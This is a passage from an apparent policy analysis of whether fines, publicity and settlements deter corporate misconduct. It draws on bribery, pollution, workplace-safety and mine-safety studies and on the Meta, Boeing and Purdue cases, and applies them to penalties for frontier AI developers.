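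Zeume (2016), in *Bribes and Firm Value*, compared 1,097 British companies by how much of their business was in corrupt countries. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average had an abnormal return 0.7 percentage points lower around that date, or about $12.9 million. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between a company with seven British subsidiaries and one with six in Britain and one in Russia. An early draft of the paper (Zeume, 2013) put the gap between a company operating only in the most corrupt regions and one operating only in the least corrupt at 6.2%.

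The 0.7% fall suggests that investors had expected bribes, or at least freedom from a strict bribery law, to raise profits. If managers had mainly been paying bribes for their own benefit, a tougher law should have helped shareholders. The fall combines lost future business, expected fines and the cost of new controls, which honest companies must also pay for, so it doesn't measure past gains from bribery.

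Zeume offers some evidence that lost business was a large part of it. Direct competitors that the Act did not cover gained 0.5% relative to other foreign companies, which makes sense if investors expected them to win contracts. British companies' sales outside the rich countries of the OECD then grew 12 percentage points more slowly than foreign companies' sales, with a larger gap in the most corrupt countries. British companies also opened fewer subsidiaries there.

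Zeume tries to rule out the cost of controls as the reason companies lost value by noting that foreign companies with British operations lost value too, although he believes they were exempt from the duty to have controls. This argument is weak because section 7 of the Act, as passed, applies to any company that does business in Britain. Share prices were also volatile in March 2009, and shares in companies that sell to developing countries may have moved differently for reasons unrelated to bribery. The slower growth in sales is harder to attribute to other causes. It covers 2007 to 2012, but enforcement of the Act began only in July 2011, so if the Act caused the slowdown, much of the effect came from the threat of prosecution.

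### Siemens, ABB and Ericsson

Karpoff and colleagues put the bribes paid by the German company Siemens at $1.79 billion, the largest total in their sample. Siemens settled with American and German authorities in December 2008, and Crippa and colleagues put the penalty at $1.6 billion. By these figures, the penalty was smaller than the bribes.

Siemens had changed its leadership before the settlement. German police raided its offices in November 2006, its chairman and chief executive both left in 2007, and Peter Löscher became the first chief executive from outside the company. The settlement also required an independent monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel, who served for four years. Siemens has not had a comparable American settlement since. The new managers, the monitor and the money Siemens paid may all have contributed to that, and one company's history isn't enough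 to separate their effects.

The Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB settled with the American authorities three times:

- In 2004 it paid about $16 million over bribes in Nigeria, Angola and Kazakhstan.
- In 2010 it paid $58 million over bribes in Mexico and kickbacks in Iraq. The authorities let ABB report on its own compliance work.
- In December 2022 it agreed to a criminal penalty of $315 million for bribing an official at South Africa's state electricity company.

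The South African bribes date from 2014 to 2017, after both earlier settlements, so ABB did reoffend. By 2022 it had disciplined employees and reorganised its compliance department, and prosecutors again decided not to require an outside monitor.

The American authorities also penalized Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, twice. In December 2019 it paid more than $1 billion over bribery and false records in several countries, under an agreement that included a monitor. In March 2023 it pleaded guilty and paid another $207 million because it had broken that agreement by withholding information about its earlier conduct, and the monitor stayed for an extra year. The authorities did not accuse it of paying new bribes after 2019.

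The contrast between Siemens and ABB does not by itself show that a large enough penalty works, because Siemens also had new leaders and close supervision, and ABB's first two penalties were tiny for a company of its size. More generally, Crippa and colleagues report that over 40% of FCPA actions are followed by another against the same company within ten years. That figure exaggerates reoffending, because one investigation often uncovers older bribes, and companies with many cases are counted many times.

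It is also hard to tell whether investors reward a clean-up. In *Does Conviction Matter*, Alexander and Arlen argue from economic theory that they should, because a company that replaces its managers and improves its controls should lose less of its reputation, whether or not a court convicts it. They do not test this argument on these three companies.

### When the chance of a penalty depends on the government

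Companies' chance of paying a penalty under the FCPA changed in 2025, although the law hardly did. On 10 February President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new FCPA cases for 180 days. In June the department resumed enforcement with narrower priorities, which include bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies or threatens national security. NYU's *Implications of Pausing FCPA Enforcement* (2025) notes that the February order also told the Attorney General to consider remedies for past "inappropriate" cases. Companies could therefore hope to undo penalties they had already accepted.

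The Justice Department's criminal settlements with companies fell from nine in 2024, worth $1.357 billion, to three in 2025, worth $122.8 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for January 2026* (2026). The SEC seems to have stopped bringing FCPA cases. Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* found none in 2025 and about a dozen prosecutors remaining in the Justice Department's FCPA unit. By July 2026, the department's website listed only one corporate action for the year, against Scoular.

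Investors seem to have noticed the change immediately. Crippa and colleagues studied 261 listed companies that had previously faced an FCPA case or investigation. On the day of Trump's order, their shares returned 0.69 percentage points more than the model predicted, a combined gain of about $39 billion. The average company gained $160 million, slightly more than the average FCPA fine. *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies* (Rubenfeld, 2025) reports that companies under investigation at the time gained the most.

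A gain of 0.69% is surprisingly large. If each of these companies had a 40% chance of another case, and that case would cost 2.37% of its value, the average for bribery without fraud charges, the expected cost would be 0.95% of its value. To explain the gain, investors would have had to believe that the order removed nearly three quarters of that cost, yet the order was temporary and left the law in force. Investors may have expected a much longer pause, or extra profits from new bribes. Something else may also have lifted these companies' shares that day. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore more convincing than the estimate of its size, $39 billion.

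A company that bribed an official in 2025 could still be prosecuted under the next president, who will take office in January 2029. The law firm Proskauer points out that prosecutors have five years to bring a case, and up to three more if they need evidence from abroad, so they could bring charges over a bribe paid in February 2025 until early 2030 or even 2033. Individuals remain at risk too. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty to bribery charges that prosecutors had announced in 2013.

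Segall, Drew and Sawyer (2026), in *Anti-Corruption Enforcement and Compliance*, therefore call reports of the law's demise exaggerated. They are right that the threat of enforcement remains, but a company weighing the gain from a bribe against the penalty will consider how likely enforcement is. Suppose a strict government would catch 6% of bribing companies and a lenient one 1%. If the two are equally likely to be in office when the evidence surfaces, the company faces a 3.5% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be about 1.7 times as large to deter as well as it did when strict enforcement was certain.

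### From contracts to model releases

An early release, like a bribe, brings in money before any penalty arrives. The revenue starts within weeks, while a fine or judgment may come years later, perhaps under a government with different priorities. The gains from early releases may also be uneven, as they are in bribery. If a few releases are worth far more than the rest, a penalty large enough to deter an ordinary release could fail to deter those few.

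Bribery differs from releasing a risky AI model mainly in its secrecy. A bribe is plainly illegal, so a company's chance of being penalized depends largely on whether anyone finds out. A model's release is public and often lawful, so the chance of a penalty depends on whether any rule forbids the release, whether victims can trace their harm to the model and whether a government chooses to act. More investigators would raise the chance of a penalty for bribery but do little about a risky release that breaks no law. The bribery figures are a closer guide to what developers can hide, such as failed safety tests or incidents that they have a legal duty to report.

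Authorities can also take back the profit from a corrupt contract, but a developer cannot hand back an early lead over its rivals.

Zeume's results suggest a further problem for any country that acts alone, because competitors outside the law's reach gained when British companies became more cautious. The Bribery Act limited this problem by covering foreign companies that did business in Britain. An AI law could do the same by covering every developer that sells its models in the country, wherever it trains them.

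## Checking whether companies behaved better after penalties

A company can have a clean record after a penalty because it stopped offending or because nobody caught it again. ABB paid three American bribery penalties and Siemens only one, but that doesn't prove Siemens became more honest. To find out whether a penalty changed conduct, researchers need to measure the conduct itself, such as how much waste a factory discharges or how many workers it injures.

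### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose a measure of conduct that does not depend on later convictions.
2. Record it before and after the penalty.
3. Record it over the same period at similar companies that did not face the penalty, and subtract their change from that of the penalised companies.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose a regulator fines several companies, and researchers calculate the average number of violations per company in the year before the fines and the year after.

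| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fined companies | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Similar companies | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| Estimated effect of the fines | | | −5 |

The similar companies improved by 3 without being fined, perhaps because new equipment had made compliance cheaper. The estimate of −5 assumes that the fined companies would also have improved by 3 without the fines. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. Regulators also tend to fine companies after an unusually bad year. Researchers have to allow for this, because the next year would probably have been better anyway.

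Comparing fined companies with similar unfined ones can underestimate the effect of fines, because the unfined companies may also have improved after hearing about the fines (general deterrence). Subtracting their improvement then removes part of the effect being measured. The best companies for comparison resemble the fined ones but answer to a different regulator, so they learn little about their own risk from the fines.

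#### When the record changes and the conduct does not

Most records of misconduct include only what somebody noticed:

recorded violations = violations committed × share that inspectors find or companies report

If a company commits 100 violations a year and inspectors find 20% of them, the record shows 20. If the agency then loses staff and its inspectors find only 12%, the record shows 12, the same fall as in the table, although the company has not changed. The count also falls if inspectors start to classify serious violations as minor ones, or if companies respond to a fine by reporting less. Conversely, a regulator that sends out more inspectors after a scandal may find more violations even if companies are behaving better.

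Researchers can partly correct for differences in the amount of inspection by dividing violations by hours of inspection. They can also use a measure that doesn't depend on inspectors, such as workplace deaths or pollution readings from a sensor in a chimney.

### Fines at pulp and paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines how American paper mills responded to fines on other mills. Each of the 217 mills had a permit that limited its discharge of two pollutants, suspended solids and organic waste that uses up the oxygen in water. The mills reported their discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited. Between 1988 and 1996, the reports showed 423 violations. The 23 responsible regulators imposed 24 fines for them, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

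Shimshack and Ward estimated how a fine changed the chance of a violation, allowing for inspections, paper prices, the season and lasting differences between states. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by 64% across all mills in the state. The fined mill's own additional response brought the total reduction to 67%, but this addition was too small to distinguish from zero. A study comparing fined and unfined mills in the same state would therefore have found almost no effect. In the second year, the reduction common to all mills was about 27% and no longer statistically significant.

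The expected fine seems too small to explain such a large response. The fines averaged about $2,700 across all 423 violations, which is trivial for a major paper mill. Managers may have feared heavier fines for repeat offences, bad publicity or a hostile regulator. The size of the fine also seemed to matter much less than whether the regulator had imposed one. A fine twice as large went with only about 7% fewer violations. However, this estimate assumes a smooth relationship between the size of a fine and its effect, so it could easily miss a level above which fines have a much larger effect.

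The authorities also issued 44 formal warnings and orders without fines, which had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that news of a penalty works only as a reminder, because a formal warning is a reminder too. But warnings probably attracted less attention than fines.

The mills wrote the reports themselves, so they could have misreported their discharges. Shimshack and Ward found that mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and an employee who deliberately falsified a report could go to prison. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with the managers beforehand, so a dishonest mill could have temporarily cut its discharge to match what it usually reported. There were also few fines, and only eight of the authorities imposed any. A state that fined a mill may have become tougher in other ways at the same time, and the mills may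 have responded to those changes.

### What publicity adds to a fine

The mill study cannot separate the effect of a fine from the effect of the news about it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) could do so because of a rule at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. OSHA did not announce the rule, so employers could not aim for a penalty just below the cutoff.

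Local newspapers are far more likely to write about an employer fined $41,000 than about a similar one fined $39,000. Because the fines are almost identical, a difference in how the employers behave afterwards should come from the publicity. Economists call this kind of comparison, between cases just above and just below a threshold, a regression discontinuity design.

In a 2017 draft, Johnson found that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a fall of 73%. By comparison, an earlier study estimated that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. OSHA also carried out fewer inspections prompted by deaths or other serious accidents at the neighbouring workplaces, which leniency in recording violations wouldn't explain.

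Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. In the 2017 draft, the estimate was at least 40. The difference probably comes from counting employers farther away, since Johnson reported in 2022 that the effect reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres from the offender. Within that distance, a press release improved compliance about 75% as much as inspecting every workplace would have. The exact number of inspections is therefore less reliable than the finding that publicity had a large effect.

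A press release can change managers' behaviour by showing them that the regulator is active or by reminding them about safety. It can also help workers demand safer conditions or higher pay. The draft supports this last explanation, because employers improved only where labour unions were strong. Managers elsewhere could read similar stories about OSHA, but their workers had less power to act on them. An American Economic Association article on the research noted that declining unions and struggling local newspapers might weaken the effect.

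#### Publishing what was already public

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, studied the effects of requiring companies to report information that was already public. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required publicly traded mine owners to include their safety violations in their financial reports. They also had to report any order about an imminent danger within four business days. The mine-safety regulator already published these violations on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection.

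Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at mines whose owners had to make these reports than at mines whose owners did not, and injuries fell by 13% more. The safety improvements came with lower output per hour of work at coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Minor violations, which owners did not have to report, did not increase. This suggests that inspectors did not produce the fall in violations by recording serious cases as minor ones. Public anger about the disaster may also have put more pressure on listed companies. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. They found no difference between the responses of listed companies and other mine owners, which makes this explanation less likely, though the anger may have been greater in 2010.

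Investors seem to have noticed the reports. Shares fell an average of 0.41% when a company reported an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The reaction was larger than when the same kind of order appeared only on the regulator's website.

For frontier developers, a press release about a notorious failure would probably add little, because newspapers would already be covering it. Publicity could add more for failed safety tests or smaller incidents that customers and staff do not know about. A rule like the one for mines could require listed developers to disclose such incidents in their financial reports. The rule would cover Anthropic and SpaceX, but not OpenAI until it goes public. Skilled AI researchers can easily find other jobs, which may give them some of the bargaining power that unions gave the workers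 in Johnson's study, but they would have to care about the incident to use it.

### Cleaner plants and higher electricity bills

A company can also reduce the harm at one site without reducing total harm, or comply and pass the cost on to somebody else. The power industry offers a good test because instruments continuously measure emissions from large plants' chimneys. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) compares American plants that had been penalised for breaking air-pollution rules with plants within 100 kilometres that had not been. The data cover 2001 to 2020, with a window of up to eleven years around each case.

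| Pollutant | Change in total emissions | Change per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | −38% | −12% (not significant) |
| Sulphur dioxide | −45% | −15% |
| Nitrogen oxides | −28% | −6% |

The penalised plants became cleaner. They burned less coal and more gas, and spent more on pollution controls. But emissions per unit of electricity fell much less than total emissions, so much of the fall in total emissions came from generating less electricity.

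If demand stayed the same, other plants must have generated more. Foroughi and colleagues found no significant shift of production to the penalised companies' other plants, where emissions also fell. Their check did not cover rivals' plants, some of which were in the comparison group. If those rivals took over the lost production, some of the pollution moved to their plants, and the study overstates the benefit by counting both the fall at the penalised plant and the rise at the rival's. An alternative analysis in the paper found larger cuts in emissions but no significant fall in generation, so it is unclear how much production the penalised plants lost.

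The utilities passed the cost on to their customers. Those with a penalised plant spent about $139 million more on production, but their revenue rose by about $161 million and their operating income hardly changed. Their electricity prices rose by 4.8%. In a wider set of price data, prices rose by 15.9% in states where independent producers generated little of the electricity, and did not rise significantly where they generated more. Competition therefore seems to limit how much of the cost a company can pass on. When customers pay, a penalty can still make a utility clean up the plant that broke the rules, but shareholders of other utilities have less reason to fear being penalised.

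A frontier developer might restrict a model in the country that fined it and sell the unrestricted version elsewhere. A count of incidents in that country would then show an improvement, even if the worldwide total stayed the same.

### Pooling the studies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others into an average effect. It pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of several measures.

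Regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and that result varied with the type of study. Laws and punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies. Combining measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, preferably alongside other measures.

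This need not contradict the mill study. The mills faced monthly reporting and yearly inspections as well as fines, so they were under a combination of measures even if the researchers could isolate the effect of a fine. Shimshack and Ward also say that earlier studies of pollution enforcement looked only at the punished plant and so missed how other mills responded. The average effect may also have fallen short of significance because sanctions work for some offences and not others, or because the studies were too small to detect an effect.

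The evidence behind the averages was poor. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues could calculate an average for only 19 of 40 categories in their earlier review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). Some of those averages suggested the intervention had made offending worse. Older studies and those without experiments or statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, so weak methods may have created some of the apparent effects. Some studies measured only what people said they would do in a hypothetical situation. No national database records corporate offences the way police statistics record burglaries.

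The two reviews also disagree about regulatory policy. The 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues found that it had a consistent effect on individuals but none on companies. In the 2016 review, it was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, rates its confidence in the 2016 review as low. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out plans for an update, which the Initiative lists as ongoing. Until a better review appears, the individual studies with careful comparisons are more useful than the pooled averages.

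### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Fines worked on the paper mills under conditions that AI regulators mostly lack, although frequent inspection might be fairly easy to arrange. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year, and the law requires at least four inspections a year at underground mines. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of workplaces in 2016, so publicity can apparently replace some inspections. A regulator doesn't need inspectors to discover that a developer has released a model, but inspectors with access could see which tests the developer skipped beforehand and what the others found, which outsiders cannot see. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could keep staff at all of them year-round.

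AI developers' conduct is much harder to measure. A mill's permit limits the quantity of a pollutant, which a laboratory can check, but there is no comparable unit for a model's risk, and a reckless release may by luck do no harm for years. Regulators can measure narrower duties, such as whether a developer completed the tests it had promised or reported an incident on time, and fines may well improve compliance with them. Better compliance would make releases safer only if the tests detect the dangers that matter. At the mines, injuries fell along with violations, which suggests that the rules covered real hazards, but there is no similar record yet for AI safety tests.

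Penalties in these industries also came quickly. Mills were fined, on average, a little over five months after a violation, and OSHA usually set its penalties within weeks of an inspection. A frontier developer may replace a model within months, so a fine that arrives three years later may concern a model it no longer sells and decisions by managers who have left. The effect of a fine on the mills fell by more than half in the second year. If AI developers respond similarly, one large fine every five years would leave long periods with little deterrence, and smaller, more regular fines might work better. Regulators could impose such fines quickly for a missed report, but much less easily for harm whose cause is disputed.

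The mills dealt with the same authority every month over the same two pollutants, so when one was fined, the others learned fairly precisely what to expect. Frontier developers release far fewer products, and each new model may have capabilities that earlier ones lacked. If a developer were fined because its model leaked private messages, a rival would learn little about how the regulator would treat a model that helped someone break into a bank. The rival would still learn that the regulator is willing to take a rich company to court.

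With so few releases, it would also be hard to prove that a fine had worked. If six developers each released four major models a year, there would be 72 releases in three years, compared with the 32,953 monthly observations in the mill study. All six would know about the fine, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. A law that applies only above a certain size creates a cutoff like OSHA's, but too few developers would be close enough to it to compare. Researchers might learn more by comparing how the same model is released in different countries. If a developer repeatedly releases its models later, or with stronger safeguards, in countries that can fine it heavily, the threat of a fine probably has some effect, unless translation, local demand or other rules explain the difference.

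## Companies that paid and continued

There are too few frontier developers for the kind of statistics researchers gathered on paper mills, so arguments about AI penalties often rest on the history of a single company. Meta, Boeing and Purdue Pharma are common examples because each paid American authorities a large sum and later got into trouble again.

Purdue admitted in court that it had broken the law again. Regulators have twice accused Meta of breaking an order not to mislead its users, but Meta has not admitted doing so and no court has ruled on the accusations. Boeing deceived its regulator and later delivered an aircraft with missing bolts, which was a different kind of failure.

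### Meta

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, accused Meta, then called Facebook, of misleading users about who could see their information. Facebook settled and accepted an order, final in August 2012, that prohibited further deception and required a privacy programme with outside assessments every two years. This first penalty did not include a fine, but the government could seek fines if Facebook broke the order.

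According to the FTC (2019), Facebook broke its 2012 privacy order within four months by removing a notice from its main privacy page that told users their friends' apps could collect their data. The apps could still do so. In April 2014 Facebook promised to end the practice, but it gave existing apps another year, and the agency alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme during these years.

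In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook's shares fell 6.8% on the next trading day, a loss of about $36 billion. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion without admitting the allegations. It also paid $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had accused it of misleading investors, as the Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook* reports.

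Nobody has published a good estimate of what Facebook gained from the alleged misconduct. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) explained that he voted against the settlement partly because he believed the company's gains exposed it to a much larger penalty, and he complained that the majority cited no analysis of those gains. The FTC's 2012 penalty against Google had been more than five times Google's unjust gain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* argues that Facebook probably earned nothing close to $5 billion from the alleged misconduct. Without a figure for the gain, neither side can show whether the fine was large enough.

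The three commissioners in the majority, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), instead compared the fine with Facebook's income. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* put it at about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. The commissioners doubted that a judge would have awarded nearly as much. In an earlier case against the satellite broadcaster Dish Network, the theoretical maximum was over $727 billion and the court awarded $168 million. This is a strong argument for settling, but a company may be able to afford even the largest fine the FTC could get.

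By the time Facebook paid the $5 billion fine, it had grown enough to do so easily. The fine was nearly the company's entire revenue for 2012, the year the order took effect, so a manager who foresaw it then would have had good reason to be alarmed. It equaled 33 days of revenue in 2018 and would have equaled nine days in 2025, when revenue reached $201 billion.

#### The share price in 2019

Facebook's shares closed up nearly 2% on the Friday in July 2019 when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement with the company over data privacy, according to Fox Business' *FTC approves $5B Facebook settlement over data privacy probe*. The shares rose as much as 3.6% in after-hours trading on 24 July, when the agency officially announced the settlement. Commentators often cite these gains as proof that the fine did not worry investors.

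The second gain is poor evidence, because Facebook published its quarterly results the same day. Kelleher (2019), in *Facebook Earnings*, reported revenue of $16.9 billion, up 28% and above the $16.5 billion analysts expected. Investors had also known the approximate size of the penalty since April, when Facebook set aside $3 billion and warned that the total could reach $5 billion. As with Volkswagen, the clearest loss came when the misconduct became public, and the official penalty added little to it.

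#### Who bore the cost

Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. The settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from claims over past breaches of the order. Chopra objected that his colleagues cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg, even though the order had required Zuckerberg to help ensure compliance.

Simons and colleagues replied that the new order would restrict Zuckerberg in other ways. An independent committee of the board would oversee privacy, and he did not have enough votes to remove its members on his own. Each quarter he would have to certify that the privacy programme complied with the order, and he would risk civil and criminal penalties if he lied. This gives him a personal reason to care about compliance, but Chopra pointed out that the programme mostly required Facebook to document privacy risks and left the company to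 decide how much data to collect.

Shareholders then sued the directors for at least $7 billion, alleging that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Insurance Journal, 2025). The two sides settled for $190 million, less than 3% of the original claim, after one day of testimony in July 2025. A court approved the deal in April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay.

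In their paper on corporate convictions, Alexander and Arlen considered a bargain like the one alleged here, in which managers protect themselves by accepting a worse deal for the company. They thought it unlikely at large public companies, because prosecutors must justify their decisions about individuals to supervisors, and most directors are independent. But they were writing about companies whose owners do not run them, and independent directors have less power over a founder who controls the votes. The Meta case ended before a judge could decide whether such a bargain took place.

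#### The accusations since

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking both the 2012 order and its replacement, which a court had approved in 2020. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an outside assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme that the agency considered a substantial risk to the public, and the commissioners voted 3–0 to proceed. TV Technology's *FTC Proposes Ban on Facebook Monetizing Youth Data* reports that the FTC also alleged that some app developers kept access to users' data until mid-2020, after Meta had promised to cut them off. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

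Meta disputes the allegations. Its lawyer argued at a hearing that the FTC had no authority to rewrite the order (FTC, 2024). An appeals court ruled in May 2025 that the trial court still had jurisdiction over the settlement, and in April 2026 the government asked that court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). More than three years of litigation have mainly been about who may change the order, and whether Meta broke it remains undecided.

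In a separate case about harm to children, Meta reached a settlement with American states on 26 August 2026. The states had claimed that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and misled the public about the dangers. Meta denied wrongdoing. Reports of the settlement's size range from $12 billion to $18 billion, mostly because part of the payment is conditional. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026), Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, but the total could rise to $17.1 billion under certain conditions, such as comparable settlements by other social media companies.

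Paid in equal yearly instalments and discounted at 10%, $12.2 billion is worth about $7.5 billion today. Each instalment would be 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The company's shares rose by about 1% on the day, according to The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026). Mint's *Meta shares jump 4% as Facebook parent settles major teen addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports a 4% rise, but appears to have used an intraday price. Investors had good reason to be relieved, because the states had said they might seek up to $1.4 trillion at trial.

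The settlement's restrictions may matter more than the money. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This condition is a sensible way to deal with competition, since Meta would lose less from a strict limit if teenagers could not switch to another app to avoid it.

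Meta also agreed to pay about $459 million to settle the remaining state claims over Cambridge Analytica, more than eight years after the scandal broke.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how the software worked. The deception helped Boeing persuade the FAA that airline pilots needed only short computer-based training and no simulator time.

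In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, which meant the Justice Department would drop a fraud charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Most of the money was $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, an expense Boeing had already allowed for in its accounts. Another $500 million went to the families of the dead, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million.

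Prosecutors had estimated that Boeing saved $243.6 million, the same amount as the fine, by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to pay, and to pay immediately. Boeing lost far more from the crashes. Its shares fell about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, a loss of roughly $27 billion, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. With losses that large, deceiving the FAA made financial sense only if the chance of disaster was below about 1%, though the technical pilots had probably not made that calculation.

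Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits and later paid $1 million to settle allegations that he had misled investors. Prosecutors charged only Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, over the deception, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four retaining bolts. This manufacturing failure was separate from the earlier fraud, although the same pressure to deliver aircraft quickly and cheaply may have contributed to both.

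In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this. It agreed to plead guilty that July, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the families, and spent $455 million on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the charge in November, though he criticised the deal.

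The 2021 agreement was meant to threaten Boeing with prosecution if it breached the terms. When the department found a breach, Boeing paid more money and avoided a conviction. Other companies with similar agreements may conclude that the threat is weaker than it looks. Some executives did lose their jobs over the accident, however. Muilenburg's successor, Dave Calhoun, announced in March 2024 that he would leave, and the head of the commercial aircraft division left immediately.

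### Purdue Pharma

Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to marketing the drug with misleading claims about the risk of addiction and abuse. The company agreed to pay about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to lesser charges and paid $34.5 million between them, but did not go to prison.

A conviction can bar a drug company from selling to federal health programmes. Because an affiliate was convicted instead of Purdue Pharma, Purdue could continue selling to them. Alexander and Arlen describe this as a general technique prosecutors can use to convict a company without triggering the sanctions that would hurt it most.

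In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted that between 2007 and 2017 it had marketed opioids to more than 100 medical providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting drugs to illegal use, while assuring the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had effective safeguards. It also admitted paying illegal kickbacks to encourage prescriptions. The methods were different from the first case, but the drug and the owners were the same, and the illegal conduct resumed almost as soon as that case ended. Purdue is the only one of the three companies proven to have reoffended.

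The 2020 penalties included a $3.5 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture. Purdue had filed for bankruptcy a year earlier, so the government expected to collect only a small part of that directly. Between 2008 and 2016, the Sackler family, which owned the company, had taken out about $11 billion, much of which went to taxes. These withdrawals left Purdue unable to pay the later penalties. They also explain why the 2007 penalty did not reach the owners, who could take profits out each year. Purdue was private, so it had no public share price to reflect the damage.

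In November 2025 a judge approved a bankruptcy plan under which the Sacklers give up Purdue and pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. The payment resulted from thousands of later lawsuits over the opioid epidemic and came too late to influence what Purdue did after 2007.

### When the company pays and the manager does not

The earlier condition for deterrence treats a company as a single person. Suppose an early release is worth $1 billion to a company and has a 20% chance of leading to a $10 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $2 billion, so the company should wait. But the executive who makes the decision owns 0.1% of the shares and will receive a $5 million bonus for releasing on time.

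| Effect on the executive | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Bonus | +$5 million |
| Share of the company's expected loss of $1 billion | −$1 million |
| Total | +$4 million |
| If the company would take back the bonus after a penalty | +$3 million |
| If she would also lose her job, at a cost to her of $20 million | −$1 million |

The executive releases the model even though it is a bad decision for the company. A clawback, which would make her repay the bonus, doesn't change her mind because she still has an 80% chance of keeping it. She waits only if she also expects to lose her job.

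Penalties also deter less when they come long after a release. The executive who approved it may have sold her shares and moved to another company by then. The shareholders who bear the loss may have bought their shares years after the release and gained nothing from it.

Founders with large stakes do feel the company's loss, but their voting control protects their jobs.

#### Arlen and Kraakman's argument

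Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that even a company that wants to obey the law may react badly to a large fine. Companies are often best placed to discover their employees' crimes, but looking for them also produces evidence against the company.

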